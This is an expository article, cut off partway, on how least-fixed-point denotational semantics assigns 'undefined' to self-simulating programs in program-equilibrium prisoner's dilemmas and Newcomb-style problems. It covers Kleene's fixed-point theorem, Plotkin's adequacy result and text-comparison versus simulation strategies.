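# Least-Fixed-Point Semantics and Non-Termination of Self-Simulating Programs

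## Programs that simulate themselves and the question of what they return

A self-simulating program runs its own source code, directly or through a second program that runs the first, and uses the result. Game theorists study such programs in games whose players submit programs instead of moves, where each program can read and run the others. Decision theorists study them in problems where an agent faces a predictor that works by running a copy of the agent. In both settings, a program's answer can depend on itself. If the program also lacks a base case, in which it answers without calling itself again, the computation never finishes.

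Denotational semantics, the mathematical theory of what programs mean, has a standard value for a computation that never finishes, called "undefined" and written ⊥. That value describes programs as they actually run. Decision theorists also want to know what would have followed if a program had returned a different answer, and it is less obvious that "undefined" is the right value in that case.

### Two programs that copy each other

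The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without knowing the other's choice. In the version that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses, the payoffs are these, with player 1's number first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
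| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives an easy way to remember the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player chooses between raising their own payoff by 1 (defecting) and raising the other's by 3 (cooperating). Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

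In the program version of the game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs C or D. The earliest proposals for cooperation, by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit this program get 3 each, and neither gains by switching to another. But the comparison is purely textual, and *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) recounts that Howard already saw that a few added spaces would make two such programs count as different.

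A player who cares about how the opponent behaves, not how its code is written, might submit the copying program instead. This program runs the opponent on the copying program's source code and returns whatever the opponent returns. It returns C against a program that always cooperates and D against one that always defects. A player replying to an already submitted copying program earns 3 by submitting a cooperator and only 1 by submitting a defector. Oesterheld makes this point in the interview, and adds that the scheme fails when the players submit simultaneously and both choose the copying program.

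Source code is the text of a program's instructions, so one program can take another's source code as input. To simulate a program is to run its source code on some chosen input and use the output. A program halts if it finishes after finitely many steps and returns an output. Otherwise it runs forever, and any person or program waiting for its output waits forever too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) allows for programs that never halt by defining simulation as a function that runs a program on given inputs and outputs whatever the program outputs, "if anything". A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that any program can be written so that it reconstructs its own source code.

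Now suppose both players' programs, A and B, are copying programs, and a referee runs A to find player 1's move.

1. The referee starts A on B's source code. A's one instruction is to run B on A's source code and return the result, so A starts B and waits.
2. This run of B has one instruction too, which is to run A on B's source code and return the result. B starts A and waits.
3. This run of A is the same computation that the referee started in step 1, on the same input. It starts another run of B and waits.
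4. That run of B is the same as the one in step 2, and it starts another run of A.

After a thousand steps there are a thousand unfinished runs, each waiting for the one it started. No run ever returns an action. Suppose some run did, and consider the first one to do so. It can only return what it received from the run it started, so that run must have returned even earlier, which is a contradiction. The referee must also run B to find player 2's move, and that run never returns either.

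On a physical computer, each unfinished run takes up memory, so the chain of simulations ends in a crash. Organisers of real tournaments set time limits. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, describes a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold that disqualified any program that ran too long. Theorists rely on conventions. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld assumes either that every program halts or that the game treats a failure to halt as some default action, such as defection (D). Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome and the players' utilities undefined when programs do not halt against each other. If the default is D, two copying programs earn 1 each, the payoff of mutual defection, because the rules assign D to both, although neither program returned it.

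### What the equations allow

One can also describe the pair without running anything. Let x be what A returns when it plays B, and y what B returns when it plays A. A returns whatever B returns, and B returns whatever A returns:

x = y
y = x

Both equations hold if both programs cooperate, if both defect, or if both run forever. The last case works because a program that waits for an output that never comes never returns one itself. Each program has three possible results, so there are nine combinations, and the other six all fail. For example, A can't cooperate while B defects, because A copies B. A also can't cooperate while B runs forever, because A would have returned an answer without receiving one.

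Mathematicians call a solution of this kind a fixed point because the equations, used as a rule for computing new values from old ones, return it unchanged. The copying pair has three fixed points, and tracing the calls picked out one of them. The equations alone don't single out that one. They are symmetric between C and D, and a reader who saw only them and the payoff table might well choose mutual cooperation because its payoff is 3.

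Sometimes running forever is the only solution. If A still copies its opponent, but B runs its opponent and returns the opposite action, then x = y and y = the opposite of x. No assignment of C and D satisfies both equations. When run, the programs call each other endlessly, as before, so x and y are both undefined. This satisfies both equations, because B cannot return the opposite of an action it never receives.

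Van der Hoek and colleagues deliberately take the equational approach. They let a player's strategy depend on the other players' behaviour, including future behaviour, so they have to define which outcomes are sensible when the conditions are circular. They call an outcome coherent if the conditions in each player's program justify every decision that player makes. By that standard, "cooperate if the other cooperates, otherwise defect" has two coherent outcomes when played against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Endless waiting is not a third, because the definition covers only actions that players take.

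LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method does not correspond to an algorithm. This is the difficulty with the copying pair. Anyone who wants the answer (C, C) has to add a rule for choosing it, because the programs as written contain none.

In the same paper, LaVictoire and colleagues call simulating the other agent a natural-seeming strategy, but note that it leads to "an infinite regress when two such agents are pitted against one another". They replace simulation with a search for proofs about the opponent, as do Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the simulation but has the program cooperate outright with some small probability.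 His 2022 note states that for this to work between two such programs, at least one player's probability must be above zero, since otherwise each program only copies the other.

A related regress had appeared a few years earlier in discussions of prediction that didn't involve any particular program. In Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, an agent wants to cooperate only if the other agent will cooperate if and only if it predicts the first agent's cooperation. The other agent wants the same thing, so each condition contains the other. Yudkowsky thinks one can cut the regress short in the prisoner's dilemma, because two agents who reason alike about a symmetrical problem will reach the same conclusion, and (C, C) is better than (D, D). He had no general method for problems without such symmetry. His shortcut amounts to listing the solutions in which the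 agents act alike and taking the one with the higher payoff, a comparison that two copying programs never reach when run.

### Newcomb's problem and the override

Yudkowsky contrasts that regress with a case he regards as manageable because the other party's act depends only on the agent's choice. This is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. A very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, sets out a transparent box and an opaque box, and the agent can take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

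Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of agents, told AXRP (2021) that Omega may be very smart or may just have a huge computer, and is powerful enough to simulate the person choosing. If the agent is a program, Omega can run its source code and fill the box according to the output. Let x be the agent's choice and p Omega's prediction. Then p = x, and the agent's program supplies the equation for x. The agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. As long as the simulation is faithful, it cannot get $0 by taking a single empty box or $1,001,000 by taking both with the million inside.

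Knowing what it would get for each action would help the agent choose well. A decision counterfactual states what would result if the agent's program returned a given action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why such statements are awkward. A deterministic program will take exactly one of its available actions, so a counterfactual about any other action describes a world in which the program does something it does not do.

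The usual tool is the intervention, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. In a graph, this means cutting the agent's action off from its usual causes, setting it to a chosen value, and following the consequences. In equations, the intervention do(x = a) replaces the equation for x with x = a and leaves the other equations unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, do(x = one box) gives p = one box and a payout of $1,000,000, and do(x = both) gives p = both and a payout of $1,000.

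Those results depend on what x stands for. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it physically brings about, and overrides only the agent's bodily choice. Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, so p does not change and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Soares and Fallenstein favor overriding the output of the agent's algorithm instead, which changes every instance of the algorithm, including the copy that Omega ran. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the same idea with programs: if program S returns Y instead of Z, then any program that calls S on the same input receives Y. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, also represents the decision-maker as a computational process, and concludes in favor of taking one box. Soares and Fallenstein, writing a few years later, still knew of no fully satisfactory way to make precise the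 idea of overriding an algorithm's output.

Suppose the agent also has Omega's source code and tries to learn the prediction by running it. The agent takes one box if the run predicts one box, and both if it predicts both. Its equation becomes x = p and Omega's is still p = x, which is the copying pair with different variable names. Without intervention, the agent never chooses and Omega never fills the box. Under do(x = one box), however, the loop is gone and p equals one box, so the agent receives a million dollars in the counterfactual.

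An override does not always remove every loop. Suppose, as an artificial example, that Omega makes its prediction by running its own code on the same agent and returning the result. Its equation is p = p, which do(x = one box) leaves unchanged. This equation has three solutions. If the prediction is "one box", the agent receives $1,000,000. If it is "both", the agent opens an empty box. If Omega runs forever, there is no payout.

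For the original copying pair, one can settle the matter by running the programs, which never return an answer. This test is less convincing once an output has been overridden, because the equations then describe a situation that the agent's own program does not produce. One could hold that any solution is acceptable, or that a counterfactual should end in a definite result whenever the equations have such a solution. Against this, one could reply that the rest of the system still consists of programs, which do under the override what they would do if someone ran them. It remains to settle which solution of its equations describes what a self-simulating program returns, and whether running forever is still a legitimate solution after one of the outputs has been overridden.

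## How the least fixed point gives a looping program the value undefined

The equations of two copying programs have three solutions. The one that matches what happens when the programs run is the solution in which neither returns anything. A general rule in denotational semantics picks out this solution. The rule orders the possible results by how much information they carry and takes the lowest solution in that order.

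### The information order

A program that returns C or D, if it returns at all, has three possible results: C, D and ⊥. The information order, written ⊑, places ⊥ below C and D. Every result is also below itself, and the order relates no other pairs, so C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C are both false. This is an example of a flat domain, a set of definite values on one level with ⊥ below them. The whole numbers with ⊥ below them also form a flat domain, in which 2 ⊑ 3 is false because the order does not depend on size. The order does not depend on payoffs either, so C is not above D even though mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player.

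The logician Dana Scott and the computer scientist Christopher Strachey worked out this approach at Oxford. In *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971), they read x ⊑ y as "x approximates y", meaning that y may add to what x specifies but may not change any of it. For a single answer, either nothing has arrived yet or the whole answer has.

For a program that simulates itself, F(x) denotes what the program returns when its simulation returns x. F(⊥) is what it returns when the simulation never finishes. The program and its simulation have the same result, so that result must satisfy x = F(x).

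For any program of this kind, F must be monotone, meaning that F(x) ⊑ F(y) whenever x ⊑ y. For example, suppose the program returns C even though its simulation never finishes, so that F(⊥) = C. The program returned C without receiving anything from the simulation, so it would also have returned C if the simulation had been going to finish later with C or D. F(C) and F(D) must therefore also be C. Learning the simulation's result can make an undefined output defined, but it can't change an output that is already defined.

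The function "return the simulation's answer, or D if it never finishes" breaks this rule. It sends ⊥ to D and C to C. Since ⊥ ⊑ C, monotonicity would require D ⊑ C, which is false. The rules of a game can treat a failure to halt as defection because they are not computations, but a program that just waits for the simulation's answer cannot, since it can never distinguish a simulation that will never finish from one that needs one more step. The program can instead return C as soon as the simulation finishes, whatever the answer. That function sends ⊥ to ⊥ and both C and D to C, so it is monotone.

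A function is strict if it returns ⊥ whenever an input is ⊥. Adding 1 to a number is strict, because the sum can't be computed without the number. Swapping C and D is strict too. If the swap sent ⊥ to C, monotonicity would require it to send C to C as well, but it sends C to D. The same argument, applied to the input D, shows that it can't send ⊥ to D.

### Kleene's fixed-point theorem

The theorem that gives a solution uses limits. The limit of a rising sequence x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ … is the least value at or above every member. In a flat domain such a sequence can change only once, from ⊥ to a definite value, and its limit is the value it settles on.

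Limits matter more when the unknown is a whole function. A function f lies below a function g if f(n) ⊑ g(n) for every input n, which means that g agrees with f wherever f returns a value and may return values on further inputs. A sequence of functions can keep rising forever, with each function returning a value on one more input than the last. Its limit returns a value on every input where some function in the sequence does.

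F is continuous if it is monotone and preserves limits, meaning that applying F to the limit of a rising sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … gives the limit of F(x₀), F(x₁), F(x₂), …. In a flat domain every monotone function is continuous, because a rising sequence changes at most once before reaching its limit. For functions on functions, Tarlecki gives an informal test in *Semantics & Verification*. F is continuous if each value of F(f) depends on only finitely many applications of f, which is necessary for a program to compute that value in finite time.

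Kleene's fixed-point theorem applies to any domain that has a least element ⊥ and in which every rising sequence has a limit. If F is a continuous function from the domain to itself, then the limit of ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), ... is the least fixed point of F.

1. The sequence rises. ⊥ lies below everything, so ⊥ ⊑ F(⊥). F is monotone, so applying it to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(F(⊥)), and one can repeat this indefinitely.
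2. The limit is a solution. Call it p. By continuity, F(p) is the limit of F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), ..., which is the original sequence without its first member. Removing ⊥ from the front does not change the limit, so F(p) = p.
3. No solution lies lower. Let q be any solution, so that F(q) = q. Then ⊥ ⊑ q, and applying F to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ q. Repeating this shows that every member of the sequence lies below q. Since p is the lowest value above all the members, p ⊑ q.

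The members of the sequence are the approximants. Applying F to ⊥ n times gives the program's result when its runs may nest n deep, counting the outermost run, and anything deeper is undefined. The theorem says that the program's value is what these cut-off runs approach as the cutoff moves down. (Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge call the result Tarski's fixed point theorem, after the logician Alfred Tarski.)

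If the function is not monotone, the sequence may not keep rising. In *Denotational Semantics*, O'Connor (2023) takes the function on the numbers and ⊥ that sends ⊥ to 1, 1 to ⊥, and everything else to 0. Starting from ⊥, the sequence alternates between ⊥ and 1 forever. The function has a fixed point, 0, but the sequence never reaches it.

When the unknown is a function, monotonicity alone does not ensure that the limit of the approximants is a fixed point. Suppose f takes a number or the word "all" as input, and F builds a new function from f as follows. The new function returns 1 on input 0 and f(n) on input n + 1. On "all" it returns 1 if f returns a value on every number, and otherwise ⊥. F is monotone. Each approximant returns a value on only finitely many numbers, so the approximants and their limit are all undefined on "all". But the limit returns a value on every number, so applying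 F once more gives 1 on "all", and the limit is not a fixed point. No program computes this F, because it would have to finish infinitely many calls before answering.

Scott and Strachey prove without approximants that a least solution exists. They work in a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a lowest element above it. For a monotone F, they collect all the elements y that lie below every a with F(a) ⊑ a, and they show that the lowest element above this collection is a fixed point. It is the least fixed point because every fixed point is such an a. This argument needs no continuity, but it does not describe a computation. A complete lattice must also have a top element, which the proof by approximants does not need. Scott and Strachey read this element as "overdefined" and admit that it is less obviously useful than ⊥.

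### Factorial, which has a base case

The factorial function multiplies the whole numbers from 1 up to n, so that fac(4) = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The usual recursive definition has a base case at 0:

fac(0) = 1
fac(n) = n × fac(n − 1) for n above 0

Here the unknown is the whole function. F takes any function f and returns the function whose value is 1 at 0 and n × f(n − 1) elsewhere. Multiplication is strict, so n × ⊥ = ⊥. Oregon State University's *Denotational Semantics and Domain Theory* builds the approximants from the function that is undefined everywhere:

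| | fac(0) | fac(1) | fac(2) | fac(3) | fac(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fac₀ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| fac₁ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| fac₂ | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| fac₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| fac₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | ⊥ |
| fac₅ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

The base case supplies the 1 in the second row, and each later row uses the row above it to fill in one more column. For example, fac₄(3) = 3 × fac₃(2) = 3 × 2 = 6. Once a value appears, it never changes. Every column eventually fills in, so the limit is the factorial function, defined on every whole number.

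A base case helps only if the calls reach it. The same slides define a function called grow, with grow(0) = 1 and grow(n) = grow(n + 1) − 2 for all other n. The first approximant has the value 1 at 0 and is undefined elsewhere. So is the second, because grow(1) needs grow(2), which is still undefined, and the same goes for every larger input. The sequence has stopped rising, and the least solution is undefined everywhere except at 0. Run on input 1, the program calls itself on 2, then on 3, and moves further from its base case each time. (The equation has other solutions, one of which doubles every n above 0.)

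### Four programs that simulate themselves

Some programs have no input to shrink, and each run simulates an exact copy of itself. The only unknown is the program's own answer. The following four programs do different things with the simulation's result.

| What the program does | F(⊥) | F(C) | F(D) | Least solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the simulation's answer: x = x | ⊥ | C | D | ⊥ |
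| Returns the opposite answer: x = not x | ⊥ | D | C | ⊥ |
| Waits for the simulation, then returns C | ⊥ | C | C | ⊥ |
| Returns C without waiting | C | C | C | C |

Both x = x and x = not x give F(⊥) = ⊥, so every approximant is ⊥. Although C and D both satisfy x = x and neither satisfies x = not x, the two programs fail in the same way, because neither has an answer to copy or reverse until its simulation has one.

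It is less obvious that the program that waits and then returns C never returns. A reader can tell from the code that C is the only answer it could ever give, and x = C satisfies its equation. But the program must finish the simulation first, and the simulated program must do the same. Its F is strict, so every approximant is ⊥.

The last program returns C at the first approximant and at every later one. It may contain a line that starts a simulation, as long as computing C doesn't require the result. Whether code behaves this way can depend on the programming language. Some languages evaluate a function's argument before running the function, so a constant function applied to an endless computation never returns. Others pass the argument unevaluated, so the same code returns C at once.

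### Why a self-simulating program can answer only by ignoring the simulation

These four programs illustrate a general result. If F is monotone on a flat domain and F(⊥) is a definite value c, then F is constant. Every x satisfies ⊥ ⊑ x, so monotonicity gives c ⊑ F(x). The only value at or above c is c itself, so F(x) = c for every x.

If F is not constant, then F(⊥) = ⊥, so ⊥ is the least fixed point. So if a program's input never changes, and it runs a copy of itself and uses only the copy's answer, it returns something only if its own answer does not depend on the copy, including on whether the copy finishes.

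One can check the result by counting. There are 27 functions from {C, D, ⊥} to itself, and 11 of them are monotone. Nine of these have F(⊥) = ⊥ and any values for F(C) and F(D). The other two are the constant functions C and D. A program can compute any of the nine by waiting for its simulation to finish, then looking up the result in a table and returning it, or looping forever if the entry is ⊥. All nine have ⊥ as their least solution.

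Gordon Plotkin (1977) relies on the same fact to define an operator that takes a test f on the whole numbers and reports whether any number passes. The operator can return "true" once it finds a number that passes, but it can't return "false" by checking every number, because there are infinitely many. It returns "false" only when f(⊥) is false. In that case f gives its answer without using its input, so by monotonicity it is false on every number.

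The result does not apply to factorial because factorial has a separate unknown for each input. Its value at 3 depends on its value at 2, which depends on its value at 1, and the chain ends at 0. A program that simulates an identical copy of itself on identical input has only one unknown, which depends on itself.

### Two programs and parallel or

With two programs, the unknown is a pair of results, and one pair lies below another if each component lies below the corresponding component of the other. If each program copies the other's result, then F(x, y) = (y, x). F maps the lowest pair, (⊥, ⊥), to itself, so both results are undefined. The same happens if one program copies and the other reverses, which gives F(x, y) = (y, not x).

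Something new can happen when a program combines two sources. Suppose it runs two computations in alternating steps and returns C as soon as either one returns C. It returns D only if both return D. Logicians know this function as parallel or, with C in the role of "true" and D in the role of "false":

| | second is C | second is D | second is ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first is C** | C | C | C |
| **first is D** | C | D | ⊥ |
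| **first is ⊥** | C | ⊥ | ⊥ |

A monotone function of one input must be strict if it is not constant, but this does not hold for functions of two inputs. Parallel or is monotone and not constant, yet it can return a definite value when either one of its inputs is undefined.

A self-simulating program can use this. Let A apply parallel or to a simulation of itself and a simulation of B, where B simply cooperates. The equations are x = por(x, y) and y = C. The approximants are (⊥, ⊥), then (⊥, C), then (C, C), so A returns C while its simulation of itself is still running. The single-variable result still holds here, because once y is C, por(x, C) returns C for every x, and A's answer does not depend on its simulation of itself. It would depend on that simulation if B defected. The equation would then be x = por(x, D), which is x = x again, and A would never return.

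A alternates between the two computations because it may not be clear in advance which one will finish. A program that simulated itself before simulating B would never get to B. Simulating B first works here, but it would fail if B never returned and the other computation returned C.

Plotkin considers a related device, the parallel conditional. An ordinary conditional, "if p then u else v", waits for p. The parallel version also returns an answer when p is undefined, provided that u and v have the same value. The program that waits for its simulation and then returns C can be written as "if the simulation cooperates then C else C". It returns C with the parallel conditional but never returns with an ordinary one.

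### Kleene, Strachey and Scott

Two theorems named after Kleene bear on self-simulation. Under the 1938 theorem, a program can obtain its own source code, so self-referring programs exist. The fixed-point theorem addresses what such a program's equation means when it has several solutions, which the 1938 theorem does not. Both belong to the theory of recursive functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, logicians originally based that theory on a class of recursive definitions, which they used as a mathematical model of computation.

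Strachey wanted to give each expression in a programming language a mathematical object as its meaning, much as the binary numeral "101" means the number five. He presented an early version of this approach at a conference in September 1964. Seven years later, he and Scott called that paper quite unsatisfactory from a mathematical point of view, because it made no attempt at rigour and some of the objects it used were not known to exist.

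Scott and Strachey discuss a loop that performs a test and, if the test succeeds, carries out an action and starts again. Otherwise it exits. The loop's meaning should be a function from the machine's state before the loop to its state afterwards, and this function has to satisfy an equation that mentions the function itself. If every function must return a value on every input, the equation has no solution for some tests and actions, just as x = not x has no solution among C and D. Other researchers, including David Park, had already solved this problem by allowing functions that return nothing on some inputs. The equation then always has a least solution. Scott and Strachey went further and made the missing result a value, an "embodiment" of the undefined, so that the same order and the same fixed-point argument apply to states, to functions on states, and to functions on those functions.

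Programs that accept programs as inputs, such as a copying program, raise another problem. Let V be the collection of all values that programs handle. V should then contain the functions from V to V, but by Cantor's theorem there are more of these functions than members of V if V has at least two members. Admitting only continuous functions, of which there are far fewer, avoids the problem. Scott and Strachey argue that this excludes no computable functions, since all computable functions are continuous.

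In October 1969, on leave at Strachey's group in Oxford, Scott wrote a paper in a single sitting that set out monotone and continuous functions over the integers and truth values, with a least-fixed-point operator. It also argued that the calculus in which a function may apply to itself lacked a mathematical interpretation. The next month he found one. In the preface to *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY*, Scott (1993) calls the discovery "both gratifying and embarrassing". He left the October paper unpublished for more than twenty years, but it circulated privately and led others to develop its ideas. He announced the broader theory in November 1970, in *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation*. By 1972, *Fixpoint Approach to the Theory of Computation* was using least fixed points to justify methods for proving that programs are correct and that they terminate.

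### Adequacy: ⊥ and programs that never stop

All of this concerns mathematical objects. Scott and Strachey ended their 1971 paper by calling the relation between a language's mathematical semantics and its implementation an essential topic for further work. This relation is crucial for self-simulating programs, because one could accept that ⊥ is the least solution of x = x and still doubt that a computer running such a program would do anything that could be called ⊥.

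Plotkin settled the question in 1977 for PCF ("programming language for computable functions"), a small language based on the system in Scott's 1969 paper. PCF has whole numbers, truth values, functions, a conditional, and operations for adding 1, subtracting 1 and testing for zero. Its recursion operator Y takes a function F and yields a solution of x = F(x). PCF has two definitions. The first gives every expression a meaning, and the meaning of Y(F) is the least fixed point of F. The second is a set of rules for rewriting a program step by step until a constant remains, and its rule for recursion replaces Y(F) with F(Y(F)).

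Under the rewriting rules, x = x is Y(F), where F is the function that returns its input. Y(F) becomes F(Y(F)), which becomes Y(F), so after two steps the program is back where it started. Plotkin uses this expression as his standard example of an endless computation. If F instead ignores its input and returns "true", Y(F) becomes F(Y(F)), which becomes "true". This program stops because PCF passes arguments along without running them first.

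Plotkin's theorem, now known as adequacy, states that a PCF program evaluates to a constant if and only if its meaning is the value of that constant. No constant means ⊥, so a program means ⊥ exactly when its evaluation never ends. According to a Harvard University summary, this was the first result relating operational and denotational semantics.

If a program stops at a constant, its meaning is that constant, because every rewriting step preserves meaning. It is harder to prove that a program with a definite meaning stops. The natural proof builds up from small expressions to larger ones, but according to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, it fails when one expression applies a function to another. A function on its own is not a program and does not stop at a constant, so the claim does not cover it. Plotkin therefore proves a stronger claim, that every PCF expression is computable.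 In his definition, a program is computable if it stops at the right constant whenever its meaning is definite, and a function expression is computable if it gives computable results for all computable arguments.

The hard case is recursion, which he handles with approximants, versions of Y that unwind the recursion n times and then loop forever. The meanings of these approximants rise towards the meaning of Y. If the full program's meaning is a constant, then the program must already have that meaning with some approximant in place of Y, because a rising sequence in a flat domain can only have a definite limit by reaching it. This limited program therefore stops at that constant, and the full program can follow the same steps, so it stops there too.

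The theorem holds even though PCF can't express every function in the domain. Parallel or is in the domain, but no PCF program computes it, because PCF always works on one part of an expression at a time. Plotkin constructs two expressions that test whether a given function behaves like parallel or. Both loop forever if it does not, but if it does, one returns 0 and the other returns 1. The two expressions therefore have different meanings, yet no PCF program can tell them apart, since none can supply a function that passes the test. This mismatch affects which expressions count as equal, not which programs stop. The adequacy theorem still holds when Plotkin adds the parallel conditional to PCF. He also gives several different mathematical semantics for the language, and in each of them a program means ⊥ if and only if it never terminates.

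The same method works with two unknowns. The copying pair becomes one recursive function f, with f(0) for A's answer and f(1) for B's, where f(0) = f(1) and f(1) = f(0). Its least solution is ⊥ at both inputs, so by adequacy neither evaluation ever stops. This agrees with the trace of the referee's run, but the method doesn't require tracing the pair, and it applies to any set of programs that PCF can express.

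PCF programs can call themselves and each other but cannot read each other's source code. This restriction does not matter for a program that runs its own source code and uses only the answer, since a recursive call would supply the same x to F(x). If the program also counts the steps its simulation takes, two simulations with the same answer can lead to different results, so there may be no function F for the theorem to apply to.

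## Running, reading, timing and proving: which uses of source code the theorem covers

The least-fixed-point theorem requires a function F that turns a simulation's answer into the program's own answer. A program that receives source code can run it and collect an answer, but it can also compare the text with another text, stop a simulation after a set number of steps, or search for a proof about what the code would return. For some of these uses no such F exists, and for others F exists but the program can return an answer that is not the least fixed point.

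### Running the code

A player's program is extensional if it responds the same way to any two opponents that compute the same function, meaning that they return the same results on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs. The copying program is extensional because it can't respond differently to two opponents that give the same answer.

In 1955 John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved that extensional programs meet the conditions of the fixed-point theorem. Their result concerns partial computable functions, which are functions computed by programs that may not return a value on every input. *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017) states it for operations that, like a player's program, take a program and return a single value. If such an operation is computable and extensional, it is monotone and continuous. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (Kavvos, 2016) states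 the result for operations that turn one program into another, and adds the converse: every continuous operation whose results on finite functions are computable comes from an extensional transformation of program texts.

The theorem depends on the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose an extensional program G is not monotone. Then there are functions f and g, where g agrees with f wherever f returns a value, such that G returns C against an opponent that computes f but not against one that computes g. Now take any program p and build an opponent as follows.

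1. The opponent starts computing f on whatever input it receives, and runs p alongside.
2. If p ever halts, the opponent also starts computing g on the same input.
3. It returns the first answer that either computation produces. The two answers can't conflict, because g agrees with f.

If p never halts, this opponent computes f, and G returns C against it. If p halts, the opponent computes g, and G does not return C. Anyone could therefore decide whether p halts by running p and G in parallel until one of them finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

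Continuity has a similar proof. The opponent computes f on the nth input if p has not halted within n steps, and loops otherwise. It therefore computes all of f if p never halts, and only a finite part of f if p halts. A program that returned C against f but against no finite part of f would again detect that p runs forever.

Plotkin's adequacy theorem concerned a language whose programs can't see each other's code, but Myhill and Shepherdson's theorem also covers programs, in any programming language, that receive source code as input. If such a program's answers depend only on how that code behaves, they form a monotone and continuous function F, so a least solution exists. A pure simulator, which runs the code it receives and uses only the answers, also provably computes that least solution. Kavvos reproduces a proof by the logician Piergiorgio Odifreddi for programs that refer to themselves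 in this way, by induction on the length of the computation. Any answer that a run takes from its copy comes from a shorter run that has already finished. If every shorter run agrees with the least solution, then so does this one, because F is monotone.

In any programming language, then, a pure simulator that runs its exact copy can return an answer only if it ignores the copy's output. Pure simulation also limits the outcomes that players can support. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs which compare their source texts can support roughly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs restricted to simulation cannot support all of these outcomes unless they share a source of randomness.

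### Reading the text

McAfee and Howard's program compares its opponent's source code with its own, without running either, and cooperates only if the two match. Comparing two finite texts takes a finite number of steps, so the program halts against every opponent, including a copy of itself.

The text-comparison program, A, is not extensional. Let B be a program that also cooperates only with the text of A, but whose own code contains one extra space. A and B return the same action against every opponent, yet A cooperates with A and defects against B. A's action is therefore not a function of its opponent's behaviour, so there is no F and no equation to which the fixed-point theorem could apply.

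The dependence on exact text is also the weakness of the method. Howard's added spaces make two such programs defect against each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the same happens if one program has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A player could supply a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that this is still brittle and that someone must work out beforehand who belongs on the list. The program also cannot check whether the opponent computes the same function as itself, because no program can decide that in general.

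Reading can also break the link with the least solution without making a program any less extensional. Consider a copying program with one extra line:

- If the opponent's text equals mine, return C.
- Otherwise, run the opponent on my source code and return its answer.

This program returns whatever its opponent returns against it, even when the opponent is its copy, since both then return C. Its behaviour is therefore extensional and satisfies the copying program's equations, x = y and y = x. The least solution of those equations is (⊥, ⊥), but the text check makes two copies return (C, C), which is a different solution. If the first line had D instead of C, they would return (D, D), which is also a solution.

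Kavvos presents the general form of this trick, which Hartley Rogers found. Rogers's program takes other programs as input and returns them unchanged, except for the one that the standard construction for self-reference produces from the transformation itself. It replaces that one with a program that always outputs 0. The transformation never changes what a program computes, so its least fixed point is the function that is undefined everywhere, but the self-referring program outputs 0 on every input. Extensional behaviour therefore guarantees that a least solution exists, but not that a program which inspects texts will compute it.

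The modified copying program is as fragile as the original text comparison, though it fails differently. If one of the two programs contains an extra space, neither finds a match, so each runs the other, which again starts an endless chain of simulations.

### Timing a simulation

A program can also run its opponent for a limited number of steps and return a default action if the opponent hasn't answered by then. For example, two copying programs, A and B, might each allow a simulation 1,000 steps and return D if time runs out. Simulating a step takes longer than performing it, because the simulator has to read each instruction, update its record of the simulated machine and add 1 to a counter. This example assumes that simulating one step takes 10 steps, and it ignores startup time.

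1. The referee runs A. A simulates B for up to 1,000 steps.
2. In its 1,000 steps, this simulated B can simulate only 100 steps of A.
3. In those 100 steps, the A inside B can simulate 10 steps of B, and the B inside that can simulate one step of A.

When the outermost counter reaches 1,000, the next one is at 100 and the one below it is at 10. The outermost run therefore times out first, discards the unfinished simulations and returns D. The exact overhead doesn't matter, because an inner counter always lags behind the one outside it. B also times out and returns D when the referee runs it, so the outcome is (D, D).

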